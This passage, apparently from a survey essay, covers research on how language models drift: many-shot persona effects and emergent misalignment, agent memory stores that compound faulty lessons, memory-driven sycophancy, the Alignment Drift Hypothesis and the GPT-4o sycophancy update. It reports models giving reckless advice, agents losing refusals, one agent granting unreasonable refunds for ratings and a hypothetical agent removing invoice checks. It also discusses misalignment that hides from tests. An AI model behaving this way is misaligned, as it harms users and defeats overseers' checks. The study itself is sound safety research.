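and the log-odds rise by the same amount every time. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, built a formula on this idea and compared it with the power law and two others. On seven Gemma and Llama models, all four fitted about equally well, with typical errors of 16% to 17% of the average probability. The Bayesian formula was the best at predicting a whole curve from its first 5%, but that was in small models trained on artificial data. Arora and colleagues therefore don't claim that language models are Bayesian. They also found in 2024 that safety training made harmful behavior less likely at the start, but that this protection weakened as examples accumulated.

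Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, kept the Bayesian framework but let the evidence have diminishing returns:

log o(N) = b + γN^(1−α)

Here o(N) is the odds of the demonstrated persona after N examples, b is the log-odds before any examples, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The exponent α, which is between 0 and 1, discounts later examples. If α were 0, the formula would describe simple Bayesian updating.

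The discount means the medical chatbot needs many more careless replies before the bad persona becomes likely. If γ is log 2 and α is 0.5, the first careless reply still doubles the odds of that persona, but the hundredth raises them by only about 3.5%, and the odds become even after about 100 replies instead of ten. If the persona's starting probability is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the odds become even after about 400 replies, compared with twenty without the discount. Training that makes a bad persona less likely at the start therefore helps much more if later examples count for less.

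To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of a persona saying whether it would make certain statements. The personas included a psychopath and someone who believes that life has no meaning. As the number of examples grew, the model's answers changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with data that wasn't used to fit it.

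The formula is better supported as a description than as an explanation. Its last term comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), where N counts updates to a network's weights during training. If the nth update brings a gain proportional to n^(−α), the total gain from N updates is roughly proportional to N^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues applied the same form to examples in a prompt because earlier work had found power laws there too.

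### What the curve leaves open

The persona experiment rules out the simplest kind of copying. The persona would agree with half of the statements and disagree with the rest, so a model that repeated "yes" would have been right only half the time. To do better, the model had to infer what sort of person would give those answers.

However, the test statements were of the same kind as the examples, and the answers were self-descriptions, which are a poor guide to the advice a model gives. Bigelow and colleagues also found a similar curve in a task unrelated to character. They swapped the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" on sentences from financial news, and the model gradually learned the new labelling. Learning it doesn't imply that the model came to value calling good news bad, so the shape of the curve can't show whether a model has changed its disposition or learned a local rule.

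Other evidence suggests that models rely heavily on the individual examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on many classification tasks kept improving with thousands of examples, but not because the model processed the examples together. This is more consistent with the model looking up useful examples than with it slowly forming a general picture. The benefit also depends on the task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) found that more examples improved classification and summarization but had no clear effect on translation or reasoning.

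Language models can also miss the values that a set of examples expresses. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 of a person's moral decisions and had them predict that person's other decisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 58% to 64%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's stayed at 64%. Simple statistical models trained on the same 20 decisions did substantially better, so the examples contained enough information for better predictions.

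A model may infer a pattern from the examples in its prompt and also copy from them. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, arranged 16 nouns in a grid or a ring and gave Llama 3.1 8B long lists of words made by walking from neighbor to neighbor. When the lists mixed walks from both arrangements, the model's activations represented each arrangement separately, which is hard to explain if the model only remembered which word had followed which. They then copied activations from a prompt about one arrangement into a prompt about the other. This raised the probability even of neighboring pairs that the second prompt had never shown, though the effect on those pairs appeared only in later layers. They conclude that the model inferred the arrangement and copied recent pairs at the same time. A model given examples of bad advice could also do both, though a grid of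 nouns is very different from a persona.

### Bad examples and unrelated questions

The broad misbehavior that followed training on insecure code is known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Narrow examples of bad conduct led models to give bad answers to unrelated questions. The researchers explained this as a conflict between staying safe and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

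Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the effects of examples in the prompt and of training in four open models. Eight examples of malicious replies gave an average harmfulness score of 17 out of 100 on a broad set of user requests, against 28 after training on insecure code. After training, the harm was greatest on requests that the original model represented similarly to the training data, and it fell as requests became less similar, which did not happen with the examples. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that training on narrow data does not simply give a model an evil persona.

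We can learn less about prompts from their result. They measured distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models had never seen, so there was little reason for the harm to fade with that distance. The eight examples were also replies to general questions, so harmful replies to other general questions don't show that narrow examples have broad effects.

### The same advice as conduct and as documents

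Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested both breadth and framing. They gave a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports. In one condition, the advice appeared as an assistant's replies to earlier questions, and in the other, the same wording appeared in documents for the model to consult. The model then answered one of 64 questions. The researchers ran all 64 questions with each of ten separate sets of eight examples, which gave 640 answers per condition on each topic.

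Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded incoherent answers. When the financial advice appeared as the assistant's conduct, 30.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% when it appeared in documents. For the sports advice, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gaps were 30.0 and 31.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 20 to 41 and 22 to 42. All ten sets of examples showed a gap on both topics.

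One question came from a person who felt isolated after moving abroad. When the prompt presented the advice as conduct, the model recommended cutting off all communication with friends and family back home. When the same advice appeared in documents, the model suggested learning a few basic phrases and gradually getting to know people.

Some of the 64 questions were about money, danger or health, where the model might have been applying the examples directly. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 questions unrelated to these topics, and the gaps shrank only slightly, to 27.4 and 30.0 points. People who didn't know which condition each answer came from also checked a sample of 320 answers. They judged 31% and 26% of the answers from the assistant condition to be misaligned, compared with 0% and 1% from the document condition.

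Both the content of the advice and its framing mattered. On the unrelated questions, the documents had almost no effect until the prompt presented them as behavior to follow. With that framing, 54% of answers were misaligned for both topics. Harmless documents of the same length produced no misaligned answers, even when framed the same way. A general tendency to follow instructions could explain this, since a model that follows whatever pattern it is given would answer badly only when the pattern is bad.

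Liu and colleagues also put the advice in the model's real earlier turns instead of in examples within a single prompt. This test gave the most informative result for ordinary conversations. It used 35 new questions, on which examples had produced misaligned answers 53% to 68% of the time. With real earlier turns and no request to continue in the same way, Gemini's rate was 4.8% for the financial advice and 1.0% for the sports advice. So having given reckless advice earlier in the thread did little by itself to make the model reckless about other things.

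### Differences between models

Liu and colleagues found the same gap in some other models, but not all. They used common false beliefs as well as the financial and sports advice.

| Model | Content of the examples | Misaligned, as conduct | Misaligned, as documents | Answers per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | financial advice | 30.6% | 0.6% | 640 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | sports advice | 32.3% | 0.8% | 640 |
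| Grok 4.1 | financial advice | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | false beliefs | 12.5% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | financial advice | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | false beliefs | 6.2% | 0% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 | financial advice or false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 |

The zeros in the last row rule out an effect as large as Gemini's, but not a small one. A model that gave misaligned answers 5% of the time would have about a one-in-five chance of giving none in 32 independent attempts. Several open Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent gap, even with as many as 128 examples in some tests, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

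Models also differ in whose conduct they will follow. When the prompt asked for answers that continued in the same way, Gemini gave misaligned ones about half the time, whether the earlier advice had come from its own turns or from a software tool. Grok did so in 35% of cases after its own financial advice and 19% after its own sports advice, but in less than 2% when a tool had supplied the advice. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found similar contrasts when models chose actions. Under neutral instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never continued a harmful course, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76% of scenarios.

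Even in Gemini, more examples didn't always have a larger effect. This table gives the share of coherent answers that were misaligned when the examples appeared as the assistant's conduct.

| Number of examples | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 40.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% | 27.4% | 9.4% | 14.1% | 7.8% |
| False beliefs | 3.3% | 16.1% | 14.3% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 9.4% | 12.7% |

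The effect of the financial advice was near its peak after two examples and had mostly disappeared by 32, as refusals became more common. Liu and colleagues used only one set of examples for this test, so the particular examples they added or the length of the prompt may explain the decline.

If the decline is real, neither the power law nor Bigelow and colleagues' formula describes this case. Both predict that the demonstrated behavior becomes more likely with every example if C or γ is positive, and that examples have no effect if it is zero. A Bayesian could reply that 64 reckless answers in a row are also evidence of a possibility the two-persona formula leaves out, such as a test or a trick, and that the model becomes wary as it assigns this possibility more probability.

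### A new persona or a continued pattern

The breadth of the effect is the best evidence that the persona changed. The Bayesian account predicts that a model that infers a reckless speaker from advice about shares will also answer the question about loneliness recklessly. If the model had learned only a rule about financial advice, its answer about loneliness should have stayed sensible.

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) provides related evidence from a task with no earlier replies to copy. La Cava and Tagarelli asked models to act as a person, such as Alex, who must decide how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The prompt first described something good, neutral or bad that Alex had done in an unrelated situation, and these histories systematically changed the models' choices. But the models had been told to act as Alex, so they may have taken Alex's past into account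 as part of the role, without any change in their own character.

The effect of framing fits pattern continuation better. The harmful sentences were the same in both conditions, so reading them can't explain why Gemini became reckless. The framing effect also counts against explaining the result with the theorem on implicit weight updates, because that theorem applies equally to the documents and the examples.

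The persona account can explain part of the framing effect. A careful adviser may well have reckless documents to work with, so the documents are weak evidence about who is speaking, while an assistant's own replies are strong evidence. But the account doesn't easily explain why real earlier turns had so little effect. If eight reckless replies are good evidence of a reckless speaker, they should be at least as good when they are the model's own earlier turns.

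Gemini may have treated the examples as a text about some other assistant and written that character's next line. In its own conversation, it went back to answering as itself. The broad misalignment would then be a performance, like the Assistant playing a villain, and the character would have broad traits even though the Assistant's own dispositions hadn't changed. Liu and colleagues also found that a system message telling the model to treat the advice as untrusted evidence reduced misalignment from 40–56% to zero, even when the prompt had urged it to follow the pattern. This fits the explanation, because an instruction can stop a performance more easily than it can reverse a change of character, but a strong instruction could also override a persona that depends on context.

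Topic seems to matter in ordinary conversations too. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that came up more than once in 100 conversations with Llama 3.1. The model answered some of them differently after different histories, generally more often in conversations that stayed on one topic. This suggests a more local effect than a general change of disposition.

The same eight examples made Gemini reckless in nearly a third of its answers and had no visible effect on Claude Opus 4.8. This difference is a problem for the view that the speaker is the text of a thread, because if a provider switched models after the eighth example, the next answer could change sharply even though the text was the same. The fixed-function view easily explains the difference, since different weights give different functions, but it doesn't predict which models will be susceptible.

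Gemini answered each question immediately after the examples, so these experiments don't show whether its recklessness would have lasted through a run of neutral questions, like the recipe questions in the test proposed for the breakup conversation.

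## What retrieval and memory carry from one session to the next

The reckless advice in those experiments could no longer affect Gemini once the prompt was gone. If an application had saved the advice and added it to later prompts, the effect could have lasted for months. Such a memory store gives a model with fixed weights a state that changes with experience, which the model otherwise lacks.

The office agent that pays invoices acquires such a state one batch at a time. It works through a batch, and the thread records what it did. The software then has the model write down anything worth remembering and saves the note. When the next batch arrives, the software searches the store for notes about similar work and puts the closest matches into the context. The agent acts on them, and the new thread becomes the source of the next note. In symbols,

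m(t+1) = U(m(t), h(t))

where m(t) is the store at the start of session t, h(t) is the thread of that session, and U is the procedure that adds, rewrites and deletes notes. The thread depends on what the software retrieved from m(t), so the store influences its own later contents.

### Documents, user facts and an agent's own notes

This loop doesn't exist for every kind of retrieved text. A company's document library changes mainly because people edit it. If a chatbot gives new advice about travel expenses after the company rewrites its travel policy, the chatbot's earlier replies didn't cause the change. The loop exists only if the chatbot's replies are added to the library. The closest evidence on outside documents comes from an experiment by Geng and colleagues, in which reading political texts changed models' survey answers, but those texts didn't change over time.

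Stored facts about a user come from what the user tells the model, so the feedback loop includes the user. If the model agrees with a mistaken belief, the user may repeat it more confidently, and the software may save it again. The loop is most direct when an agent keeps notes on its own work, because the same model acts, judges how well it did and writes the lesson.

### How a small bias grows or dies out

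Suppose the office agent's store contains one note against checking small invoices. Let B(t) be the expected number of such notes at session t. Then, while they are rare,

B(t+1) = (1 + g − d) × B(t)

where g is the number of new notes of this kind that each existing one causes per session, and d is the share that the software deletes or replaces. If g is 0.10 and d is 0.05, one note becomes about eleven after fifty sessions. With the two values swapped, the expected number falls to 0.08, so the bias has probably disappeared. Growth has a ceiling, since an agent that reads five notes at a time can't read more than five against checking.

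Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how one faulty lesson can lead to another. They multiply three probabilities:

- q is the chance that the records behind a new lesson include work done with a faulty lesson in the context.
- α is the chance that the new lesson is then faulty too.
- η is the chance that the software stores it.

If the three factors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, a tenth of new lessons are stored errors with a faulty ancestor. Some of them would have been faulty anyway, so g is smaller than this product suggests. Wang and colleagues say the formula doesn't prove that errors build up.

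Whether they do depends heavily on what the software saves. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three agents on GPT-4o mini with different rules for saving past tasks. One agent answered questions about patient records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network.

| What the agent added to its store | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
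|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| every task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| tasks that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| tasks that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The percentages are success rates. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agents tended to produce a similar output, so they copied mistakes as readily as good work. Strict selection made this copying useful, but it relied on an answer key. There is no answer key for how generous a refund policy should be, so checks on an agent's values would usually have to be looser, such as a model's approval or a customer's rating.

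A model that keeps rewriting its stored lessons can make them worse, even when they come from correct solutions. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it had solved every time without memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its written lessons after each puzzle. Its accuracy on the same puzzles fell to about 54%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

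Newer models that managed their own notes also improved and then declined. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still a net gain. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting the notes often removed the conditions under which a lesson applied.

These tests measure competence, but the same thing could happen to a preference. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summaries can change the strength of a stored preference. For example, a note that a manager finds checks on invoices under $50 tedious could become a note that the manager dislikes checks in general.

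### Agents that learn from their own work

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether accumulated memory makes an agent less safe while its weights stay the same. They ran a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, for three rounds on a standard set of software problems. After each round, the agent distilled strategies from its attempts. They then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those strategies in its context.

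The strategies came from ordinary programming work, and no one had tried to corrupt the agent. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

A likely reason is that a record of successful work contains many examples of doing what someone asked and almost none of declining. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives the same explanation for its finding that agents became less safe after learning from harmless tasks. *SEABench* (2026) calls such cases "endogenous misalignment" because they arise from an agent's own updates under realistic feedback. However, Shao and colleagues compared using some strategies with using none. Pasting in any page of coding advice might also have made the agent more willing to write code. If so, its particular history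 mattered less than it appears from the results.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote the memories themselves. They made up 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In one medical case, the history showed that reassuring patients and suggesting deep breaths had worked well. When a patient then reported having been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with that history in its context, suggested deep breathing. Averaged over the seven models, 71.8% of responses were unsafe with the memories, and none were unsafe without them. These results show how strongly models follow a misleading history, but the experiment didn't measure how often a real agent would accumulate one.

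A simulated customer-service agent running on Qwen2.5-72B accumulated a store of memories over 100 rounds. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its conduct was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and inferred that refunds earn high ratings. A test at round 50 would not have revealed the problem. One run with ten test requests can't establish how common such jumps are, but it does show that a single entry can change an agent's conduct after its store has looked harmless for a long time.

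Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules partly helped. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and the average rate of unsafe responses in the 40 cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of saving guidance from one task to the next. All agents could write themselves guidance for the task at hand, but some saved it for later tasks while others discarded it and kept only the records of what had happened. With Llama 4 Scout, agents that discarded their guidance completed 54.7% of simulated household tasks, compared with 26.7% for those that saved it. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. The guidance was apparently more useful for the task that prompted it than for later ones.

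### What a model remembers about its user

Products that remember their users may also lead a model to agree with them too much. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception about science, medicine or morality. They then asked a model a related question with no context, with the full conversation, or with what a commercial memory system had extracted from it. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without context but answered in line with the user's misconception when given context.

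| GPT-5.2's context | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The moral questions came from everyday stories where people largely agree on the right action, so the switches are hard to defend as respect for a minority view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

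Mem0 had this effect with an average of only 47 tokens per moral question. It tended to save what the user believed and leave out the assistant's objections. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's view (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user had admitted the mistake. Replacing the extracted memories with a prose summary of both sides reduced sycophancy on the moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so what a separate program saved or left out accounted for much of the apparent change in the model's moral judgment.

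How the prompt introduces the text also matters. Liu and colleagues found this when they presented the same bad advice as conduct or as documents. In a separate comparison, Bensal and colleagues presented extracted memories as chat history rather than as memories, and sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 31.2% to 20.0%.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from 38 students, who each asked a chatbot an average of 90 everyday questions over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

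Adding a short profile based on a student's conversations raised that rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding the full conversations raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points. Neither changed the rate significantly for GPT-5.1. The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student.

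Some of the effect may have nothing to do with the user. Unrelated, machine-written conversations raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) controls for this by giving the model someone else's profile. If the model becomes just as agreeable, it isn't responding to who the user is.

Other results suggest that memory affects models' answers to factual questions less than their opinions. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on exam questions to which the user had stated a wrong answer. Personalization did not significantly change how often eight of them agreed with the user on philosophy, or seven of them on law, though it did increase emotional validation in open-ended conversations. The small effects on science and medicine in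 the table above fit this pattern. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) tested open-ended requests for guidance, which have no correct answer, and found that stored details about a user shifted models' written reasoning by 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations. Irrelevant details used as a control had a distinctly smaller effect.

### When a personal touch becomes drift

A chatbot that remembers a user is vegetarian and stops suggesting steak has changed in the way the user wanted. Its disposition to suggest meals the user will enjoy is the same as before. As with conversation drift, the test is whether the stored text gives a good reason for the new behavior.

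A memory that is a good reason for a choice in one task can be irrelevant in another. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) paired harmless personal preferences with professional tasks. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user likes to skim novels and must choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalog. Across eight models, such memories shifted 38% to 83% of the critical settings toward the worse value, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories.

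The researchers had refined their scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so these rates describe a worst case. Some of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" in both the memory and the menu of settings. When the researchers used memories from other scenarios without shared words, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4. Dabas and colleagues also found that memory systems often drop the context of a preference, so a remark about novels reaches the agent as a general instruction to be quick.

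Sycophancy is harder to identify when the subject is moral or political. *OP-Bench* (2026) counts personalization as sycophancy when a model puts agreement with the user ahead of objectivity or accuracy. But on a contested question, people can disagree about whether a model is being sycophantic or respecting the user's values, and Jain and colleagues accept that the point at which mirroring becomes excessive is a matter of judgment. The user's approval can't settle the question, since people tend to like being agreed with, and the customer-service agent went wrong because a customer was pleased.

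How a memory should affect a model's answer depends on what the memory is evidence of. If a user prefers blunt answers, the model has a reason to be blunt. If the user sees nothing wrong with reading a partner's messages, the model has reason to expect disagreement, but not to tell them it is fine. Two flatmates might quarrel over an unpaid bill and each ask the same chatbot, from their own accounts, who is in the wrong. A well-personalized chatbot might explain its verdict gently to one and bluntly to the other. If it tells each of them that the other is to blame, given the same facts, its memories have changed its judgment as well as its tone.

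### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

These experiments cover weeks or at most a few hundred steps. In 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed the Alignment Drift Hypothesis about a much longer period. It holds that an AI system that starts out aligned, behaving as its developers intend, will generally become misaligned after enough modifications to its weights or memory. They suggest that this could happen even if developers keep rejecting versions that look misaligned, as long as the tests are fixed and imperfect. Their opening story is about an agent whose values shift as it accumulates long-term memories.

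The argument starts by comparing the loss of alignment to an increase in entropy, the physical measure of disorder. A warm pot in a cold room cools because random motion spreads its heat, and heat can be spread out in far more ways than it can be concentrated in the pot. Alignment is also a very specific arrangement, so random changes should tend to destroy it. Developers can keep a system aligned by selecting against misalignment, much as a burner can keep the pot warm until its gas runs out. But each test may become less useful as the misaligned versions that remain are increasingly ones it can't detect.

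Clymer and colleagues point out that this argument also applies to misalignment that stays hidden from every test. That is a very specific arrangement too, so the argument doesn't explain why a system would drift into it rather than out of it. Their possible answer is a counting argument: far more goals may be compatible with hiding misalignment than with being aligned, since an agent with almost any goal could have a reason to appear well behaved. They know of no experiment that has tested this.

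They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents. All start out aligned, but they differ in how likely they are to drift at each step and how easy their misalignment is to detect. Developers weed out the agents they catch. Those that drift quickly tend to disappear early, so the remaining agents drift more and more slowly, and the expected time before an agent drifts rises in a straight line with the number of steps. The chance of drifting at step t is then roughly proportional to 1/t. Adding up 1/t over many steps gives approximately the natural logarithm, so

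aligned share after t steps ≈ 1 − k × ln t

for as long as most agents are still aligned. If k is 0.05, the population loses about 12 percentage points by step 10, another 12 by step 100 and another 12 by step 1,000. The result depends on the starting population. If few agents have a drift probability close to zero, misalignment builds up much faster before selection can slow it down.

Clymer and colleagues think their own hypothesis is "probably false, at least with respect to current LLM agents", and they expect it to prove either wrong or harmless. For example, DeepSeek didn't train its reasoning model R1-Zero to be honest or harmless, yet the model's written reasoning seems mostly benign. The misaligned behavior that Clymer and colleagues have seen in other models usually resembles a character from the training data or something that training rewarded, rather than a goal the model acquired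 at random.

They also fine-tuned two models in a small experiment and measured how often each chose self-preservation over following the law. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly drifted, while misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this experiment doesn't test drift through memory.

The memory studies give the hypothesis mixed support. The decline that Zhang and colleagues found supports it, because repeated modification ruined a specific set of useful lessons. But the refunds weren't random drift, because a high rating pushed the agent in a particular direction. Unlike the warm pot, a frozen model can also be reset by emptying the memory store and starting again with the original weights.

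### What deleting the store undoes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that someone can delete a harmful document. Deletion fully solves the problem only if it restores everything the model receives to its earlier state, which most real deletions don't do.

Wang and colleagues show that removing a faulty lesson from an agent's memory doesn't remove later lessons the agent derived from it or the records of work done under its influence. If a manager deletes the office agent's note against checking small invoices, the store still holds records of fifty batches in which the agent paid such invoices unchecked and nothing went wrong. The next time the agent summarizes its experience, it may well write the same note again. To prevent this, the software would need to log which notes were in the context when the agent produced each record.

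In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested a partial reset of an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The agent began with a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with a description of a decisive agent, let the agent build up memories of users who wanted quick and confident answers, and then restored the original description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's replies to five tasks for decisiveness. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so 68% of the increase remained.

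Five tasks is a small sample, and the memories gave the agent a reason to be brisk because they recorded that its users liked brisk replies. A follow-up used 50 unrelated technical questions and answers as the memory. With these in place and the original description restored, GPT-4o mini's replies were about as far in meaning from the starting point (0.149) as they had been with the new description alone (0.153). Adding almost any text may change a reply this much, so the follow-up can't show that an old personality survived. Tallam notes that restoring the description and also clearing the memory would make the inputs identical to those at the start.

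Copies are a more practical problem. The office agent's note may have been copied into a shared library, a backup or another agent's store, perhaps reworded so that a search wouldn't find it. The agent may also have changed things outside any store. If it removed the checking step from the company's payment script, an agent with an empty memory would run the new script and pay invoices without checking them.

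A company could measure this by running the agent on the same invoices three times: with its full store, with an empty store, and with an empty store and the March versions of the files. If the agent skips 60% of the checks in the first run, 25% in the second and 1% in the third, emptying the store removes 35 percentage points of the change and restoring the files removes another 24.

Clearing the store does not undo changes in the users. The manager may have grown used to fast payments and may tell even a fresh agent not to bother with small invoices. If a chatbot has shifted people's moral judgments, as in the experiment by Krügel and colleagues, they would bring their new views to the next conversation, and the empty store would begin to fill with those views. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) raises the possibility that personalization makes a model both more persuasive and easier to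 persuade, which could leave each user in an echo chamber with a chatbot.

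## How named models have changed between versions

Clearing an agent's memory store restores its old behavior only if the provider still serves the old model, and providers change their models often. They can point an alias at new weights, or keep the weights and change the system prompt, the filters or the routing (the rules that decide which model handles a request). They can also retire a model and announce a successor under a new name.

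When a provider puts new weights under an old name, the name refers to a different model, whereas changing the system prompt leaves the model the same. On the service view, both changes alter the service, and users usually can't tell which one was made.

Differences between a model and its announced successor are less puzzling, because people know that GPT-5 and GPT-4 are different models. Researchers still call such differences "drift", as in the title of Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (2026).

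### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, using the same prompts, a low temperature and the default system prompt for both. One task was to think step by step and say whether a number was prime. In the revised paper, which used 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

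The first version of the paper reported a much larger drop in GPT-4's accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* cited those figures. That version tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks without doing any arithmetic.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers. The March snapshot called almost all of them prime, and the June snapshot called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both snapshots were guessing and that only the favored guess had changed. They distinguish a model's capabilities from its behavior. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability.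 A worse answer in June is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had lost the ability to give a better one.

The revision addresses part of this objection. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on the balanced test, so the March snapshot must have been doing something better to reach 84%, though it may not have been much better. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composite numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. About two-thirds of those are even or end in 5. A model that called these numbers composite and everything else prime would have scored about 84%. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the March snapshot gets numbers of this kind right, but it also wrongly states that 4,323 is not divisible by 3. The June snapshot called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, so its score was hardly better than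 50%.

The clearest change was that GPT-4 largely stopped following the instruction to think step by step. Its average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June. The instruction had raised the March snapshot's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but it made almost no difference in June. A tendency to write out one's reasoning when asked is a disposition, so the two snapshots differed in their dispositions, though hardly in their values. The paper also reports a change closer to one in values, which is that the June snapshot declined to answer sensitive questions and opinion surveys more often.

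Neither snapshot had drifted, and the researchers could compare them because OpenAI offered both at the same time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is little comfort to users, because a change in behavior can break a carefully written prompt as thoroughly as a loss of ability can.

A change between versions can go in opposite directions for different prompts. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024) had the March and June snapshots of GPT-3.5 sort 1,000 online comments into toxic and non-toxic. Accuracy fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a short instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when two examples were added. Only 41 of the comments were toxic, so at least 55 of the 96 extra mistakes under the short instruction were harmless comments that the newer snapshot flagged. A moderator using that prompt would have thought the model had become stricter, while one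 using the examples would probably have thought it more lenient. Developers who requested the alias gpt-3.5-turbo moved from one snapshot to the other without any visible sign of the change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a model changing character while keeping its name is GPT-4o in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

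By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and the old weights again. A user who asked the same question each day could have noticed three changes but would not have been able to tell which were changes to the weights.

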